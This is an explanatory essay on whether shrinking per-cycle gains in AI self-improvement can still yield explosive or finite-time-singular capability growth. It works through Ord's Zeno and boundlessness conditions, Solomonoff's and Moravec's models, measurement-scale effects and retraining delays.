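# Whether diminishing gains per cycle can still produce explosive AI capability growth

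## What counts as a cycle, a gain and an explosion

AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones. The models write code, run experiments and suggest what to try, and once this work produces a better model, it takes over the same jobs. Some researchers expect this feedback to speed progress up so much that they call the result an explosion. One objection is that good ideas run out, so progress should fade if each round of improvement brings less than the last.

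Shrinking gains per cycle may slow progress, but they don't have to. The pace of progress depends on the gain per year, so a smaller gain that arrives sooner can mean faster growth. Suppose one cycle raises capability by 10% in six months, and the next raises it by 8% in three. The annualized growth rate rises from about 21% to about 36%. A cycle may also use more AI researchers, chips or money than the one before it, and any of these could help sustain the gain. How far these factors can make up for shrinking gains depends on their size, and people who argue about it often use the same word for different quantities.

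### Good's argument

The case for an explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

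Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because his premises imply a better machine but not how much better it will be or how long it will take to build. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of another input holds the loop back.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to state the assumption that the argument for an explosion needs. His "proportionality thesis" is that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes it among some thirty wordings from Good onwards. If the thesis holds, a system that is 10% more capable is also 10% better at designing its successor, and the process sustains itself. Otherwise the gains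 can shrink, and the argument has to rest on something else.

### The cycle and its steps

A cycle is one round of a loop in which an AI system helps produce an improved system, which then does the next round. In a present-day AI company, a cycle runs roughly from new ideas through experiments, training and testing to use of the new model. Researchers come up with ideas for a better architecture, better training data or a cheaper way to run a model, then code them and try them out in experiments. The ideas that work go into a large training run. The company tests the finished model for ability and safety, and its staff then use it for work that includes developing the next batch of ideas.

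AI's share of the work varies considerably from step to step and is easiest to see in coding. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from under 5% before the preview release of its coding tool. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a crude measure of research, since more verbose code would raise the count without bringing the next model any closer.

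The evidence is thinner for ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic of Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, in which a model from April 2026 made the better choice 64% of the time, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and choosing well at a given decision point is a smaller task than setting a research direction.

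The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues use the same estimate. Even if code could be written instantly, researchers would still have to wait for those experiments to finish. The last step of the cycle is putting the new model to work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running its own models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but outsiders do not know how small the share was to begin with.

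There are also several loops, and their lengths differ enormously. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that redesigning the software scaffold around a model takes seconds, improving pretraining (the main training run on large bodies of text) takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades. The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research. An AI agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold while the model inside stays the same will probably run out of improvements quickly. A claim that cycles are getting shorter is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which loop was timed.

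### What a gain measures

The gain per cycle is the proportion by which capability rises in one cycle. The cycle time, which Ord calls the generation time, is how long the cycle takes in calendar time. Many discussions combine the two into a doubling time, which is how long capability would take to double at the current pace. In the example of the 10% and 8% rounds, the doubling time falls from about 44 months to about 27 even though the gain has shrunk. Ord compares a loop that doubles its input in one second with another that quadruples it in two. The loops have the same doubling time but different cycles, and this difference affects how extreme the growth can get.

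The proportional gain per cycle depends on the scale used to measure capability, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Suppose a chess program's rating rises from 2,000 to 2,100 to 2,200 over two cycles. In Elo points, the usual measure of chess strength, it gains 5% and then 4.8%, so its returns seem to be diminishing. Measured by its odds of winning, its proportional gain is the same in both cycles, because Elo is a logarithm of those odds and each 100 points multiplies them by about 1.8.

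Economists avoid part of the problem by measuring algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. By a simple yardstick from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. This measure is easy to quantify, but it is somewhat different from intelligence. A company whose algorithms become twice as efficient can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher on the same chips, but the copies are no cleverer. Ord says the models built on this measure describe a "labour explosion", and that the intelligence explosion itself has yet to be modelled. He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on its own intelligence.

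### Three kinds of diminishing returns

Someone who says that AI research has diminishing returns may mean that the gain per cycle shrinks, for example from 10% to 8% to 6%. They may mean that each further gain of the same size takes more research effort. Or they may mean that doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles what they find.

The best-known evidence concerns research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort rose steeply across a range of industries, products and firms while research productivity fell. Its most famous case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each gain is still a doubling, so rising effort per gain doesn't prove that gains have shrunk.

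Gains per model can shrink simply because models come out more often. A company that used to release a model every six months and now releases one every two months will make smaller gains per model even if its researchers are as productive as before and its overall rate of progress has not changed.

Several recent models of AI progress borrow an equation from the economist Charles Jones that keeps effort and crowding apart:

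$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology (for AI, algorithmic efficiency), $\dot{A}$ is how fast it rises, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent $\lambda$, at most 1, captures "stepping on toes", where researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent $\beta$, above 0, captures "fishing out", where researchers find the easy ideas first.

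Made-up values illustrate the effect of each parameter. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling the team raises the pace of progress by only about 41%. If $\beta$ is 1 and the team's size is fixed, the technology's percentage growth rate halves every time the technology doubles. With both values, the team must quadruple each time the technology doubles just to keep the growth rate steady.

Human teams cannot quadruple like that for long. With AI researchers, however, $L$ grows along with $A$, because better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. Whether $L$ grows fast enough depends mostly on the returns to software research ($r$), which combines $\lambda$ and $\beta$ and measures how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

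### Four shapes of growth

Take a measure of capability that stands at 1 today. The table follows it for four years along four different paths.

| Shape | Today | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Growth in each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 100% every year |
| Super-exponential, no singularity | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 100%, 200%, 300%, 400% |
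| Finite-time singularity | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | no finite value | 33%, 50%, 100%, then no limit |

In fading growth the percentage rate falls. Capability may still rise for ever, as it does in the table at one unit a year, or it may level off below some limit. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant and super-exponential when it keeps rising. Super-exponential growth has two cases. In the first, shown in the table's third row, capability becomes enormous but is finite on every date. Ord describes a similar system, which grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. It looks as if it will become infinite, but it never does if the pattern continues.

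The last row does reach a singularity. It follows a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point an unlimited number of doublings has happened. The gain per cycle stays constant, so the whole effect comes from the shrinking cycle time. Nobody could build new generations of chips in ever-smaller fractions of a second, and Ord lists other obstacles, so the model is only useful for showing what a singularity would require.

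The table also shows that the shape of growth has little to do with its speed, at least early on. For the first two years, the path that ends in a singularity is the slowest of the four. Growth can also be alarming without being super-exponential. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade's worth of progress every year.

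### What different authors call an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the last row, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the weaker case, in which AI makes its own progress accelerate without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, call growth explosive as soon as it is super-exponential. The difference is easy to miss because in the equation many of these models use, where the growth of $A$ depends on $A$ raised to a fixed power, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is no longer true once each cycle takes some minimum time.

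Other authors define an explosion by its speed. Tom Davidson himself defined explosive growth in 2021 as world output growing by more than 30% a year, one of several such thresholds that Cunningham collects. The economist William Nordhaus set the threshold for his "Singularity" at 20%. A world economy growing at a steady 35% a year would exceed both thresholds, even though its growth would only be exponential.

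People use "recursive self-improvement" even more loosely. METR, an AI evaluation organisation that employs two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI models to the making of AI models, some only for feedback strong enough to cause super-exponential growth, and some only for AI that improves itself with no human help. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and complain that researchers use the same vocabulary for systems that revise their own answers and systems that carry out AI research. Cunningham and his co-authors gave up using it as a technical term. That seems wise, partly because full automation and acceleration are separate questions, since AI could do all the research and progress could still slow.

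From here on, "explosive growth" means growth whose proportional rate keeps rising because of feedback, whether or not it is on course for infinity. "Finite-time singularity" means the narrower case in which growth is on course to reach infinity in a finite time. Anyone who sorts systems by how their gains compare from one cycle to the next has to specify which of the two they are testing for. The broader definition is more useful for real systems. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to actually reach infinity, so hardly anyone thinks AI will meet the narrower definition.

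In the broader sense, a claim of explosive growth is only as sound as the measure it uses. As the chess example shows, growth can be super-exponential on one scale and only exponential on the logarithm of that scale. A singularity depends less on the choice of measure, because if a quantity passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm.

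## When shrinking gains add up to a limit and when they do not

Solomonoff's toy model reaches a singularity on a constant gain per cycle, through shorter cycles alone. In August 2026 Ord proved a general version of this result, which also covers systems whose gains shrink. Let $T_n$ be the time the $n$th cycle takes and $\Delta A_n$ the amount it adds to capability. Capability reaches a finite-time singularity if and only if

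$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

The cycle times must add up to a finite total, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, and the gains must add up to infinity, which he calls the boundlessness condition. The Zeno condition is named after the Greek philosopher who wondered how a runner can get through infinitely many ever-shorter stretches of track.

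A singularity requires cycle times that add up to a finite total and gains that add up to infinity. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, say 5, capability can never rise more than 5 above its starting point, even if infinitely many cycles happen in a finite time.

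If the gains add up to infinity and the cycle times add up to 30 months, capability passes every level, however high, before month 30. Because the gains have no finite total, capability passes any given level after some finite number of cycles. Those cycles end before month 30 because the cycles after them still take some time.

If cycle times shrink too slowly, even enormous gains per cycle don't produce a singularity. Ord imagines a system whose $n$th cycle takes $1/n$ of a time unit, say a month, and multiplies capability $A$ by $2^A$. Starting from 1, capability grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in just over two months. But 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite total, so only finitely many cycles are complete by any given date, and capability is still finite.

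He compares it with a system whose $n$th cycle takes $1/n^{1.01}$ months, which is barely shorter, and adds only $1/n$ to capability. After two months this system has gained about 2. But its cycle times add up to about 100.6 months while its gains add up to infinity, so it does have a singularity. At month 100 capability has risen by only about 516, and the rest of the rise to infinity happens in the last two and a half weeks. For the first eight years, the system with the singularity would be the better one to live alongside.

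### Series with a limit and series without one

Whether the gains add up to infinity depends on how quickly they shrink. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, each cycle covers half the remaining distance to 1, so the total never exceeds 1, however fast the cycles run.

Gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total has no limit. Nicole Oresme proved this in the fourteenth century by grouping the terms. The sum of 1/3 and 1/4 is more than 1/2, as is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on forever.

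In the halving series, each gain is 50% smaller than the one before. In Oresme's series, the second gain is 33% smaller than the first, but the hundredth is only about 1% smaller than the ninety-ninth, and this percentage keeps falling toward zero. If gains keep shrinking by the same percentage, their sum has a limit equal to the first gain divided by that percentage. Gains that shrink by 5% a cycle add up to 20 times the first gain, and gains that shrink by 1% add up to 100 times.

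These are amounts added to capability. Percentage gains multiply instead, but they lead to a limit in the same cases. Gains of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on never take capability beyond about 2.4 times its starting level. Gains of 50%, 33%, 25% and so on take it from 1 to 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and it keeps growing by half a unit every cycle without limit. Proportional gains are easier to add in natural-log units, in which a gain of 0.1 multiplies capability by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.105.

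A total with no limit can still grow very slowly. If the $n$th gain is $1/n$, the total takes 12,367 cycles to reach 10, or about 1.4 years at one hour a cycle. Reaching 20 takes about 272 million cycles, or some 31,000 years, because each further unit needs about 2.7 times as many cycles as the last. In natural-log units, a total of 10 means a 22,000-fold improvement, which is a large gain for 1.4 years. But each later improvement of that size would take about 22,000 times as long as the one before it, unless the cycles got shorter.

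The same arithmetic applies to cycle times, but here a singularity requires the total to be finite. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose work Ord retells, noticed that it is enough for the speed of the $n$th generation to grow as $n^2$, which is slower than Solomonoff's doubling in every generation. If each generation's design time is inversely proportional to its speed, the times are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and they add up to about 1.6. If speed grows only as $n$, the times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and there is no singularity because their total grows without limit.

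### Accelerating towards a limit

Suppose a company's first cycle takes six months and adds 0.1 to the natural log of its AI's capability. Each later gain is 5% smaller than the one before, and each later cycle is 20% shorter. The table shows the company's progress over fifty cycles, starting from a capability of 1.

| Cycle | Length | Gain (log units) | Growth per month (log units) | Capability at its end | Months elapsed |
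|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 0.100 | 0.017 | 1.11 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 months | 0.081 | 0.033 | 1.57 | 20.2 |
| 10 | 25 days | 0.063 | 0.078 | 2.23 | 26.8 |
| 20 | 2.6 days | 0.038 | 0.44 | 3.61 | 29.7 |
| 30 | 6.8 hours | 0.023 | 2.4 | 4.81 | 29.96 |
| 50 | 4.7 minutes | 0.008 | 76 | 6.34 | 29.9996 |

Suppose the first cycle takes 6 months and adds 0.1 to the natural log of capability, and each later cycle takes 20% less time and adds 5% less than the one before. Growth per month then rises by about 19% every cycle, and by the thirtieth cycle it is about 146 times what it was in the first. Yet the gains add up to 0.1/0.05 = 2, so capability never exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its starting level. The cycle times add up to 6/0.2 = 30 months, so all the improvement happens within that time.

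A general rule follows. Let each gain be $s$ times the previous one and each cycle $c$ times as long as the previous one. Growth per month is the gain divided by the cycle time, so from one cycle to the next it changes by the factor

$$\frac{s}{c} = \frac{0.95}{0.80} = 1.1875$$

Growth per month rises whenever $s$ is larger than $c$, which means that cycle time falls by a larger percentage than the gain. However, the total gain is the first gain divided by $1-s$, which doesn't depend on $c$. Shorter cycles therefore mean that the limit is reached sooner, but they don't raise it.

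Until month 30 this company's growth is explosive in the broad sense, and the explosion multiplies the starting level by 7.4. How much that matters depends on what a 7.4-fold increase can do. The result is very sensitive to the 5% by which gains shrink each cycle. If they shrank by 1% instead, the total would be 10 log units and the limit about 22,000 times the starting level.

Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. In this model, a small extra improvement in AI research ability can grow for a while as it passes through successive cycles, even when total capability has a finite upper limit.

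Growth without a limit can still be slow. Suppose a rival's gains are 0.1, 0.05, 0.033 and so on, one tenth of the $1/n$ series. Its growth has no limit, but it needs about 272 million cycles to reach 7.4, the level the first company approaches within about fifty. Both companies would also need implausibly short cycles. If each cycle is 20% shorter than the last, the hundredth lasts four thousandths of a second, and any realistic minimum cycle time would end the acceleration long before then.

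### The continuous version

Most models of AI progress do without separate cycles. They use an equation $\dot{A} = f(A)$, in which $f(A)$ is the speed of progress at capability level $A$. At that speed a small step $dA$ takes a time of $dA/f(A)$, so the whole climb from the starting level $A_0$ to infinity takes

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

As long as $f$ stays positive, capability reaches a singularity if and only if this integral is finite, and $t^*$ is how long that takes. *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014) credits this criterion to W. F. Osgood, who published it in 1898.

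Splitting the climb into doublings shows that the integral is another sum of shrinking times. The next table gives the number of years each doubling takes under four rules, starting from a capability of 2.

| $f(A)$ | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | 16 to 32 | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | no finite total |
| $A \log A$ | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.22 | no finite total |
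| $A (\log A)^2$ | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| $A^2$ | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The rule $f(A) = A$ gives ordinary exponential growth. Under $A^2$, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and capability starting at 2 becomes infinite after six months. Under $A \log A$, the doublings also get faster, but the $n$th takes time roughly proportional to $1/n$. Like the terms of Oresme's series, these times add up without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. Its value at time $t$ is $A_0^{e^t}$, which Ord calls doubly exponential growth. Starting at 2, it rises to about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three.

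*Numerical integration of blow-up problems on the basis of non-local transformations* (2017) gives two quick tests for rules like these. A singularity can occur only if $f(A)/A$ grows without limit, and it must occur if $f$ grows at least as fast as $A$ raised to some power greater than 1. Both $A \log A$ and $A (\log A)^2$ pass the first test and fail the second, but only the second rule has a singularity, so rules that pass only the first test require working out the integral.

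Ord suggests that AI progress might follow $A \log A$ if $A$ is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of that number, because researchers learn from one another's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than a power above 1, partly because it avoids the infinity. But Ord admits that the zone is narrow, and that duplicated work or ideas that get harder to find could easily push a system out of it. If continuous equations were the right tool, he would consider the possibility minor.

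The usual AI models make $f$ a power of $A$, so it cannot occur in them. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from such a model but replaces smooth progress with improvements that arrive at random moments, more often as capability rises. The resulting model reaches a singularity with probability 1 if returns to software research ($r$) are above 1, and never does otherwise, so chance affects only the date.

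### Why continuous equations make singularities look easy

In a continuous equation, each improvement immediately starts to help with further improvements. If $f(A) = A^2$ and capability starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity after exactly one year. If instead each cycle takes a year and adds $A^2$ at the end, capability is 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth year, 3,263,442. With monthly cycles that each add a twelfth of $A^2$, capability is about 6.9 after one year, when the continuous version reaches infinity.

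These numbers are still frightening, but they are finite on every date. This holds for any rule $f$, because only finitely many cycles of fixed length can have happened by then. Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity, an unusual case in continuous equations, is the default when cycles take time. A singularity then requires cycle times to fall towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time.

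Li and colleagues recall that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted two thousand years of world population figures to a curve that reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. People take more than a decade to grow up and have children, so by Ord's theorem the population could never have become infinite, whatever the birth rate.

Modellers can fix a continuous equation by adding a delay, so that today's progress depends on the AI systems of some time ago. Li and colleagues find that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity from their model. Growth is still very fast. In the long run, the logarithm of capability is multiplied by $r$ in each delay period, so with their illustrative value of $r$, about 1.39, the number of digits in $A$ grows by about 39% each time.

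Burtsev's model has the same limit at a smaller scale. He calculates how many units of further improvement one unit of improvement produces, after allowing for research getting harder. If one unit produces two and each cycle takes six months, an extra bit of capability can at best double every six months. More researchers or more spending bring the system closer to that speed but cannot push it past that speed unless the cycle gets shorter.

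The average delay alone doesn't determine whether growth reaches infinity in finite time, though. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, studies equations in which growth depends on a fading memory of all past values, with recent values weighing most. In one case, the growth rate is a power above 1 of that memory, and the solution reaches infinity in finite time. These equations have no minimum delay, because some of the feedback is always nearly immediate. So even if AI improvements took six months on average to feed back into further progress, that alone would not rule out a singularity. Ruling it out requires a minimum delay for all of the feedback, which is a stronger claim, though probably a true one.

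### Changing the measure

Since there is no agreed scale for intelligence, it matters whether these results hold on other scales. Ord calls two measures "similar" when each grows without bound if the other does. Capability is similar to both its logarithm and its square root. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one on the same date.

Let $B = \log A$. If $\dot{A} = A^2$, then $\dot{B} = e^B$, and $A$ and $B$ reach infinity at the same finite time. If $\dot{A} = A \log A$, then $\dot{B} = B$, so $B$ grows exponentially and $A$ grows super-exponentially, but neither reaches infinity in finite time.

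In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose to test for a singularity with the elasticity of progress, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. They claim that this elasticity stays the same under any rescaling of the underlying scores that preserves their order. That can't be right in general. If capability follows $\dot{A} = A^2$, the elasticity is always 2. If the same system is measured by $B = \log A$, the elasticity equals $B$, which is below 1 early on and grows without limit.

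Other changes of measure do affect whether there is a singularity. Ord compares the mean time between failures, a standard engineering measure of reliability, with the percentage of correct answers. Suppose a system fails one task in ten and every cycle halves its failure rate. The number of tasks between failures goes 10, 20, 40, 80, growing without limit, while the percentage correct goes 90, 95, 97.5, 98.75 and never passes 100. If each cycle also takes half as long as the last, the time between failures becomes infinite on a definite date. The percentage correct reaches 100 on the same date, which means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on tasks of this kind.

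Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. Ord thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person, has a similar problem. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sorts of tasks in METR's benchmark, which a system could achieve while still lacking creativity or the ability to keep learning.

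The same doubt applies to algorithmic efficiency, which most of the economic models use for $A$. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ord points out that performance might level off where no such check exists, even with unlimited effective computing. A singularity in efficiency would then leave broader capability finite, and possibly below human level in some fields.

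### Shrinking gains with no limit behind them

Gains that shrink every cycle can still add up without limit if they shrink too slowly. In the worked example, the gains start 0.1000, 0.0950, 0.0903 and 0.0857. The series 2/20, 2/21, 2/22, 2/23 starts almost the same way, at 0.1000, 0.0952, 0.0909 and 0.0870. After ten cycles, capability has risen 2.23-fold in the worked example and 2.29-fold in the other series. No existing measure of AI capability could reliably detect that difference. But capability in the worked example never rises above 7.4 times its starting level, while in the other series it passes that level in the thirty-fourth cycle and keeps growing without limit. A company that has seen only the first ten cycles would therefore have to assume how the pattern continues to know whether its gains have a limit.

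The limit may also depend on the inputs staying fixed. The 5% drop per cycle might describe a company that uses the same chips and the same number of researchers every time. If extra inputs cancelled the drop, each gain would stay at 0.1 and the total would grow without limit, but by the hundredth cycle those inputs would have to make the gain about 160 times what fixed inputs would achieve. If the gains instead fell by 5% a cycle while the inputs were growing, they would fall faster once the inputs stopped growing.

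The measure itself may also have a cap, as the percentage of correct answers does. If a system starts at 90% and gains 5 percentage points, then 2.5, then 1.25 and so on, its score approaches 100% while its average time between failures doubles every cycle. A cap can be hard to spot. Jafari and colleagues define a singularity as capability going to infinity in finite time (or its rate of growth doing so at some finite level). They then fix a standard scale on which a system gains one unit each time its error, measured as a multiple of an irreducible minimum, falls by a factor of $e$. If the minimum really is irreducible, a system that starts with ten times that error can gain at most $\log 10$, or about 2.3 units. Every system's gains on that scale must then add up to a limit, even if the system is becoming explosively more capable at everything the benchmark leaves out.

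## Shorter cycles

The four-year series of computer-speed doublings, each taking half as long as the last, simplifies a model from Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). Solomonoff assumed that the price of computing halved about every four years, at a pace proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once machines could do the work of computer scientists, a steady budget would buy more artificial computer scientists each year as prices fell, and they would make prices fall faster. When the machines matched the human community in capacity, the halving time would drop from four years to two.

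In symbols, with the human community as the unit of size:

$$\dot{L} = b\,x \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\dot{x}}{x} = 0.173\,L$$

Here $L$ is the size of the whole community, human and artificial, and $x$ is the amount of computing a dollar buys, starting at 1. The budget $b$ is the share of the human community that a year's spending could match at the starting prices. The constant 0.173 makes $x$ double every four years when only humans do the research.

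For any positive budget $b$, $L$ goes to infinity in finite time. This takes about 4.5 years if $b$ is 1, 11 years if $b$ is 0.1, and 21 years if $b$ is 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the singularity by only about 17 years.

Solomonoff thought infinity "a bit high" but expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. In his equations, it reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the end and a hundred times only six weeks before, when the price of computing is halving every two weeks. He knew this price decline was the weak point. Prices had kept falling because engineers kept inventing radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies still undiscovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

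### How little speed-up is enough

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how far he could weaken such assumptions before the singularity disappeared. In his model, humans add one unit of knowledge per period, and computers add more in proportion to their total power. At first he assumed that power grows exponentially with knowledge, reasoning that innovations multiply each other's effects. A faster sorting algorithm, a simpler processor design and a denser circuit each make the other two more useful. He then decided this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete.

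So he tried a much weaker assumption, that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Total power then grows only as the square of knowledge, but knowledge still becomes infinite after about 1.6 periods. If total power grows only in proportion to knowledge, the result is ordinary exponential growth.

*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) models a quantity that grows at a speed equal to itself raised to a power slightly above 1. With a power of 1.1, the singularity comes after 10 periods, and with 1.01, after 100. Lowering the power weakens the feedback and delays the singularity, but doesn't remove it until the power reaches exactly 1.

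### What the models leave out

Both men assumed that research output is proportional to computing power, with no losses from crowding or from running out of easy ideas. Solomonoff suspected that returns would be more than proportional, because the parts of one large machine could share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk. In the mailing-list exchange *Re: Hans Moravec*, Hanson (1999) quotes Hal Finney's early objection to the proportionality assumption, which was that returns would diminish and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste effort.

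Finney was right about diminishing returns, but they may not matter much for Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found an 18-fold rise in research effort, which is about 15% per doubling when spread over some twenty doublings of transistor density. If AI does all the research and each doubling of computer speed doubles its output, each doubling takes about 58% as long as the last instead of 50%. All the doublings together then take about 4.7 years instead of four. This rough calculation suggests that ideas getting harder to find would, on its own, delay Solomonoff's singularity by only some months.

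Capital is a bigger problem. Solomonoff assumes a fixed budget for computers, with no new factories, and Moravec's equations leave out spending. Ord notes that keeping Moore's law going has taken growing amounts of capital as well as labour, and that there are practical limits to how quickly new generations of chips can come out.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had used a similar series, based on eighteen-month doublings, in an essay. In *Re: Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1998) called it an illustration of positive feedback and said that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He also thought it too pessimistic in one respect, because it covered only faster thinking and left out greater intelligence.

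### Shortening a real cycle

Most current discussion concerns software, which doesn't require building a factory between cycles. Writing code and analysing results depend mostly on how fast the AI thinks, so AI can speed up these steps of a software cycle far more than others. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives the example of a system that does a month of thinking each day. Methods such as quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision) could help achieve this.

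Better planning could reduce the machine time that experiments take. Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to remove bugs before a run starts and to stop it as soon as the important result is in. These researchers could also learn from smaller runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But small runs may become less informative as the gap in size between them and frontier models grows, and Eth and Davidson suggest that work on a far larger model might need experiments nearly as large.

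Some updates don't require a full training run. A company can change a model's prompts or scaffold, fine-tune it briefly, or perhaps modify parts of it directly. If none of these is enough, the company has to train a new model, which can take months.

Suppose a cycle consists of 12 months of research followed by three months of training. AI that makes the research ten times faster cuts the cycle from 15 months to 4.2. Even if research took no time, the cycle would still take three months, so getting below that requires a shorter training run.

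A company can shorten its training cycles by giving up some capability. When a better algorithm halves the computing needed to train a given model, the company can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. It can also do some of both. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times more efficient, and the company makes runs a third as long while putting ten times as much effective computing into each model. Using efficiency improvements to shorten cycles can therefore reduce the capability gain per cycle.

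### Does retraining stop the acceleration?

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how much this competition slows progress. It assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If retraining is ignored, its median estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to returns to software research ($r$) of about 1.25.

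With retraining, doubling the pace of progress also requires halving the training time. If five software doublings would make AI researchers smart enough to improve software twice as fast, a sixth is needed to make the training run half as long. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes six software doublings instead of five, about 20% more. If one software doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the requirement to two, so the fastest scenarios slow down the most.

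The note also contains a simulation with a much larger delay. It starts with an AI that took 100 days to train and can do all the research. Half the computing from that training run then goes into finding better algorithms and half into further training. The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite in the model, with and without the need for training.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 30 days | First run took 100 days |
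|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two results differ because the 20% figure assumes that companies have been shortening their training runs all along, as AI gradually sped up research. The simulation instead starts with software progress about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but with training runs that take as long as they did then. A sudden jump to full automation would look more like the simulation, and a gradual transition more like the 20% estimate.

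Both results rest on optimistic assumptions. The 20% estimate assumes that training can run on many chips at once without losing much efficiency, and Forethought concedes that the delay could be much larger if it can't. In the simulation, each round of training adds to what the existing model has learned. A company that had to train a new model from scratch each time would probably lose more time than the table shows.

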